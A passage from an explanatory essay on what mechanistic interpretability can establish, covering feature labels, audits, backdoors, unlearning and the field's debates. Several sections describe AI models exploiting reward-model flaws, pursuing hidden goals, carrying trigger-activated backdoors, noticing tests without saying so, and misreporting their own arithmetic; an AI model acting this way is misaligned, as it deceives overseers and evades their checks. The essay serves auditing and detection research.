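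Figures from different years are also hard to compare. Cammarata recalls that OpenAI's 2023 project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, while his own 2026 estimate was 90%. The model, the tools and the definition of success all changed between the two, so the difference does not mean that understanding grew fiftyfold.

Accuracy and clarity also trade off, since a full printout of a model's arithmetic is complete but people learn little from it. According to *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, the main directions in which activations vary in the old image-recognition network AlexNet give more complete and more understandable explanations than its most important neurons do. In Bushnaq's thread on SAEs, Leo Gao suggested judging a dictionary both by how much of the model's performance it preserves and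 by how well people can explain when its features become active.

### From labels to predictions

A label describes what a feature or neuron usually responds to. It may not be enough to predict an answer, because that requires knowing what the feature or neuron will do on a particular prompt.

In a study published in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, researchers collected ten groups of three to five features whose descriptions looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the model's output on a given prompt when they steered against it. Someone with only the descriptions would have had little basis for choosing that feature. For the prompt "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features seemed related to blue, judging by the words they promoted, but closer inspection showed that one was not specific to blue. The researchers picked these groups because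 the descriptions were confusing, so the groups don't show how common the problem is.

A feature's label can also be correct but cover more than a particular prompt uses. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to text about law and government in Texas. The legal part of the feature's meaning hardly matters for naming the capital, but it could matter a great deal in a question about a court.

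Small errors add up when several steps depend on each other. Suppose a mechanism has ten steps and a researcher can predict each correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the researcher will predict the outcome correctly about 60% of the time. So a researcher can describe single parts accurately and still predict whole answers poorly.

### Sketches, levels and a microprocessor

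*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that philosophers can help with the field's foundational problems. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, offers a useful distinction between a sketch of a mechanism and a complete description. A complete description includes all the parts, activities and connections that matter for the phenomenon, while a sketch has gaps. These may be obvious, like an empty box in a diagram, or hidden by a word such as "encodes" or "represents", which names a step without explaining it.

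By this standard, the Dallas graph is a sketch, with open gaps at its error nodes. The statement that Dallas features activate Texas features is closer to a hidden gap, because it doesn't explain how the model's weights came to connect a city with its state or how attention brought the information to the right token.

Completeness in Craver's sense is relative to a phenomenon, though, so the goal is less hopeless than it sounds. A complete account of why Llama gave "has" a higher probability than "have" in a certain kind of sentence need not explain how it writes sonnets.

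People can also mean different things by "explanation". In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels: what a system computes and why, what procedure and representations it uses, and how its physical parts carry out the procedure. For "36+59=", the first-level explanation is that Claude adds two numbers. At the second level, one path estimates the size of the sum while another finds its last digit. Strictly, the third level is about the computer chips, but interpretability researchers usually mean the neurons and weights.

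Each level of explanation supports different predictions. Knowing that Claude adds is enough to predict that it will answer 95, without looking inside the model. Only knowing the procedure gives a reason to expect that disrupting the last-digit path would leave the tens digit unchanged. Someone with a list of neurons might be able to make the last digit wrong without understanding the procedure or its purpose.

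Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this last possibility in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early video games. Engineers had designed the chip, so the researchers could compare their results with the correct explanation.

Researchers disabled each of a microprocessor's 3,510 transistors in turn and tested whether the chip could still run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Losing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and losing any one of 1,565 others had no effect. Some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors carry out basic operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game needs and another doesn't, so it would be a mistake to call any of them "Donkey Kong transistors". The activity of a few transistors also closely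 followed the brightness of the pixel the chip had just drawn, although their function was not specific to brightness.

Ablating part of a language model can likewise have a specific effect without revealing a specific function. But the comparison is imperfect. The games' programs were stored outside the chip, so its transistors contained no information about Donkey Kong, whereas a language model's knowledge is in the weights that researchers study. Interpretability researchers can also do more than disable parts, as they did when they swapped Texas for California.

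### What one traced example can establish

Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs because each shows a particular mechanism at work in a particular context. One study concerns a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score replies during post-training. The model was trained on texts saying that reward models give higher scores when a poem is followed by a second rhyme about the poem itself. The model usually wrote such rhymes, although nobody had trained it to do so.

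Using the attribution graph, the researchers traced the start of one such rhyme partly to features that represent these flaws. When they suppressed the features, the probability of the extra rhyme fell from about 48% to 12%. So in this conversation, the model's information about reward models helped cause the rhyme, and this conclusion doesn't depend on explaining the rest of the network.

Some confirmed predictions are stronger evidence than others. When Lindsey and colleagues change a feature, they hold activations in the layers before a chosen point at values they set. Some of the effects they measure in those layers therefore have to agree with the graph, whatever the original model would have done. For this reason, they rely mainly on changes in the model's output.

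An existence proof can refute a general claim by supplying one counterexample. Before studying the carrot rhyme, Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise, choosing a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line. The "rabbit" and "habit" features they found at the line break suggested otherwise. They then suppressed these features and activated one for "green", at one token position at a time, and the ending was affected only when they did this at the line break. So Claude 3.5 Haiku does not always improvise its rhymes. Qwen3-32B could still always improvise, since patching its line break hardly ever changed the rhyme.

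A partial explanation can also suggest new tests. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for the assistant's role activate features for being unable to answer a question. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other features that suppress these, which lets Claude answer. If that is right, Claude should be most likely to invent facts about people whose names it recognises but about whom it knows little. Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence of this in a case where Claude made up a paper by a researcher whose name was familiar. They also made Claude act as if it knew something it didn't by changing the features directly.

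Testing the idea properly would require many names at different levels of fame. Even if the circuit is incomplete, researchers can use it to choose which names to try.

### Absence, uniqueness and unfamiliar inputs

Finding no sign of a mechanism is much weaker evidence than finding one. The mechanism might be in the error nodes or in the attention patterns, which a graph does not explain, or it might be active only on prompts that nobody tried.

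Auditors who find nothing wrong with a model can draw a strong conclusion only if they know how often their method misses problems. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful hidden goal, and an audit would find such a goal 25% of the time (the numbers are invented). If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to 7.7%. With an audit that would find the goal 95% of the time, it would fall to about 0.6%. Lindsey and colleagues write that when their method finds no problems, this should only very modestly reduce anyone's belief that the model is dangerous.

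Finding one mechanism also does not rule out others. The model with the hidden goal had learned that reward models score recipes higher when they include chocolate, and when asked for the best ingredient in soup it answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the features for reward-model flaws changed the answer to "vegetables", but in the graph these features contributed only weakly. Features for herbs and other ordinary cooking subjects contributed more, so training had apparently also built a direct link from recipes to chocolate. That link might still produce chocolate in other recipes without the hidden goal. A researcher who relied on the suppression result alone might have wrongly concluded that the hidden goal fully explained the answer. Circuits that share few connections can also reproduce the same behaviour.

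An explanation that has passed every test may still fail on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose it correctly predicts the model's behaviour on 300 random sentences of some type. If it were wrong about 1% of such sentences, it would have only a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests, so its error rate is probably below 1%. But this applies only to the type of sentence the researchers sampled, and the Qwen circuit that did badly on the eighth object in a list shows how narrow such a type can be.

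The worst case is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on. Even if every explanation that researchers derive from ordinary prompts is correct, the trigger could activate neurons that none of those explanations include.

### Neurons as detectors, controls and evidence

An explanation with these limits may still be useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap tested this for neurons in November 2026 and compared the results with those of methods that need training. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the texts that activate them, automatic descriptions of those texts, and the words that the J-lens reads from their output vectors.

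The neurons were generally better at detecting harmful text than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Because the neurons need no such examples, they might help detect a new kind of harm before there is enough data to train a classifier.

Neurons worked better for steering, where adding their output vectors changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had added to a model, including backdoors and preferences picked up from seemingly unrelated data, which is called "subliminal learning".

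Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that training on a narrow subject leaves obvious signs of that subject in a model's activations, probably because the model overfits. Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed the signs. An auditor who succeeds with narrowly trained models might therefore do much worse with one that developed an unwanted behaviour during broad post-training.

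Shone and Dunlap's most informative result concerns "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. They examined published models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. A low score on questions about these facts could mean that the model has lost the knowledge, or that it still has the knowledge but no longer uses it to answer. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge, in a way that resembles a backdoor.

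A partial explanation is enough to show that a model still has a fact, because researchers need to find only one way to reach it. Showing that the fact is gone would be far harder.

Other tools have also produced practical results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, prose descriptions of activations revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They confirmed such findings with independent methods. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies cheating on tasks, and probes that detect it in real time. The word "know" in the title overstates this result, since an activation can accompany cheating without the model recognising it as cheating, but a monitor can use the signal in either case.

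A direction that detects a behaviour may be useless for controlling it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A steering direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect models with hidden triggers worked no better than random directions. A direction derived from the trigger itself worked better, but an ordinary user wouldn't know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage that steering does to written answers, so some reports of successful steering may be too favourable.

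Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, list more than 200 papers on practical uses of this research for safety, new abilities and efficiency. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, ask whether understanding a model makes it safer. The risks they discuss include false confidence from a partial or incorrect explanation.

### What researchers should aim for

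Expectations have changed several times. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, an outsider's account, describes high hopes after the first SAE results, followed by widespread confusion in 2024 and 2025. Since then, people have disagreed largely about how much understanding is possible and how much would be enough.

In April 2025 Amodei argued for developing something like a brain scan for models. It would reveal most kinds of problem, including a tendency to lie, so that developers could treat the problem and scan again. He argued that behaviour alone can't show whether a model deceives people, because a deceptive model would behave well when tested. He compared relying on behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. He said he would "bet strongly" on such a tool within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems"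 by 2027.

Nobody had publicly demonstrated a tool of that kind by late 2026. In Anthropic's own test, which was hard, the automated investigator usually failed to find what was wrong with a mistrained model, even with prose descriptions of activations. Amodei wrote that every advance in interpretability improves the chances of finding a problem, and he never claimed that it must be complete to be useful.

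Soon afterwards, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputed the hope that interpretability could be highly reliable in a personal essay, *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. He had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He later revised the essay to make clear that Amodei hadn't said this. In an interview that July, he set a more modest goal, which the podcast host Rob Wiblin summarises as identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other methods to fill the gaps.

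The protection this would give depends on which concepts the tool misses. Repeated checks will catch most of them if the tool misses different ones each time, but checking more often won't help if it always misses the same tenth and a plan to deceive users is in that tenth. This is why Nanda's proposal relies on combining interpretability with other methods.

His team at Google DeepMind similarly announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in December 2025, that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models towards specific safety problems on which it could measure progress. Measuring progress protects researchers from explanations that look convincing but help with nothing, as the comparison between SAEs and linear probes had shown. But a measurable task is only a stand-in for the problems people worry about, so a method can do well at detecting known kinds of cheating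 and still fail on a new one.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) reject the focus on mechanisms altogether. They write that years of work have failed to provide insight into how AI behaves, because of "a flawed foundational assumption". They argue that researchers should study systems this complex from the top down, through large-scale patterns, as meteorologists forecast the weather without tracking individual molecules.

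Some of the best results on the assistant's character support critics of studying mechanisms. Researchers can use the Assistant Axis and the emotion vectors to predict and change behaviour without explaining the neurons involved. But the claim that studying mechanisms has provided no insight is too strong. Without tracing the addition circuit, nobody would have known that Claude was wrong when it said it carried the 1, and finding a direction for arithmetic in general would not have revealed the error. Weather forecasters also rely on equations for how air moves and heats up, so forecasting isn't a clear argument against studying mechanisms.

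In August 2025, Potts responded to the field's sceptics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He describes an awkward period in which techniques are improving and successes are multiplying, while outsiders remain doubtful or dismissive. But he didn't accept every optimistic claim about the field, and a year later he called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch.

Cammarata's optimism rests on a different idea of how the work should proceed. If neurons are readable as they are, researchers can study the model directly, without first training a second network, and use AI agents to run experiments on a very large scale. A commenter on *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), an online summary of the essay, says the immediate benefit is that researchers could trace circuits without training transcoders. In the most hopeful version, readable neurons provide most of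 what the field needs, but Africa himself considers this highly speculative.

The companies that make the hopeful case also have a financial interest in it. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and Anthropic took part in a $50 million investment in Goodfire, according to VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*. Amodei writes in his essay that Anthropic will try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability. These interests make independent checks more valuable, though they don't make the companies' findings wrong.

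Arora and colleagues at the research lab Transluce, who agree that neurons are good units, raise a more technical doubt. They found that their circuits were still too large for a person to interpret easily, even for a question as simple as the capital of Texas. Making each neuron readable would not solve this, because the difficulty is how many neurons there are and how they interact.

Their own answer was to group neurons automatically, and the conversation about the five leftover pills is the best test so far of this method on complex behaviour. The two groups they found can't explain a whole reply, and the example covers only one conversation. But one group responded to the user's insult, which gives a doctor or developer a reason to test whether rude patients get more dangerous advice.
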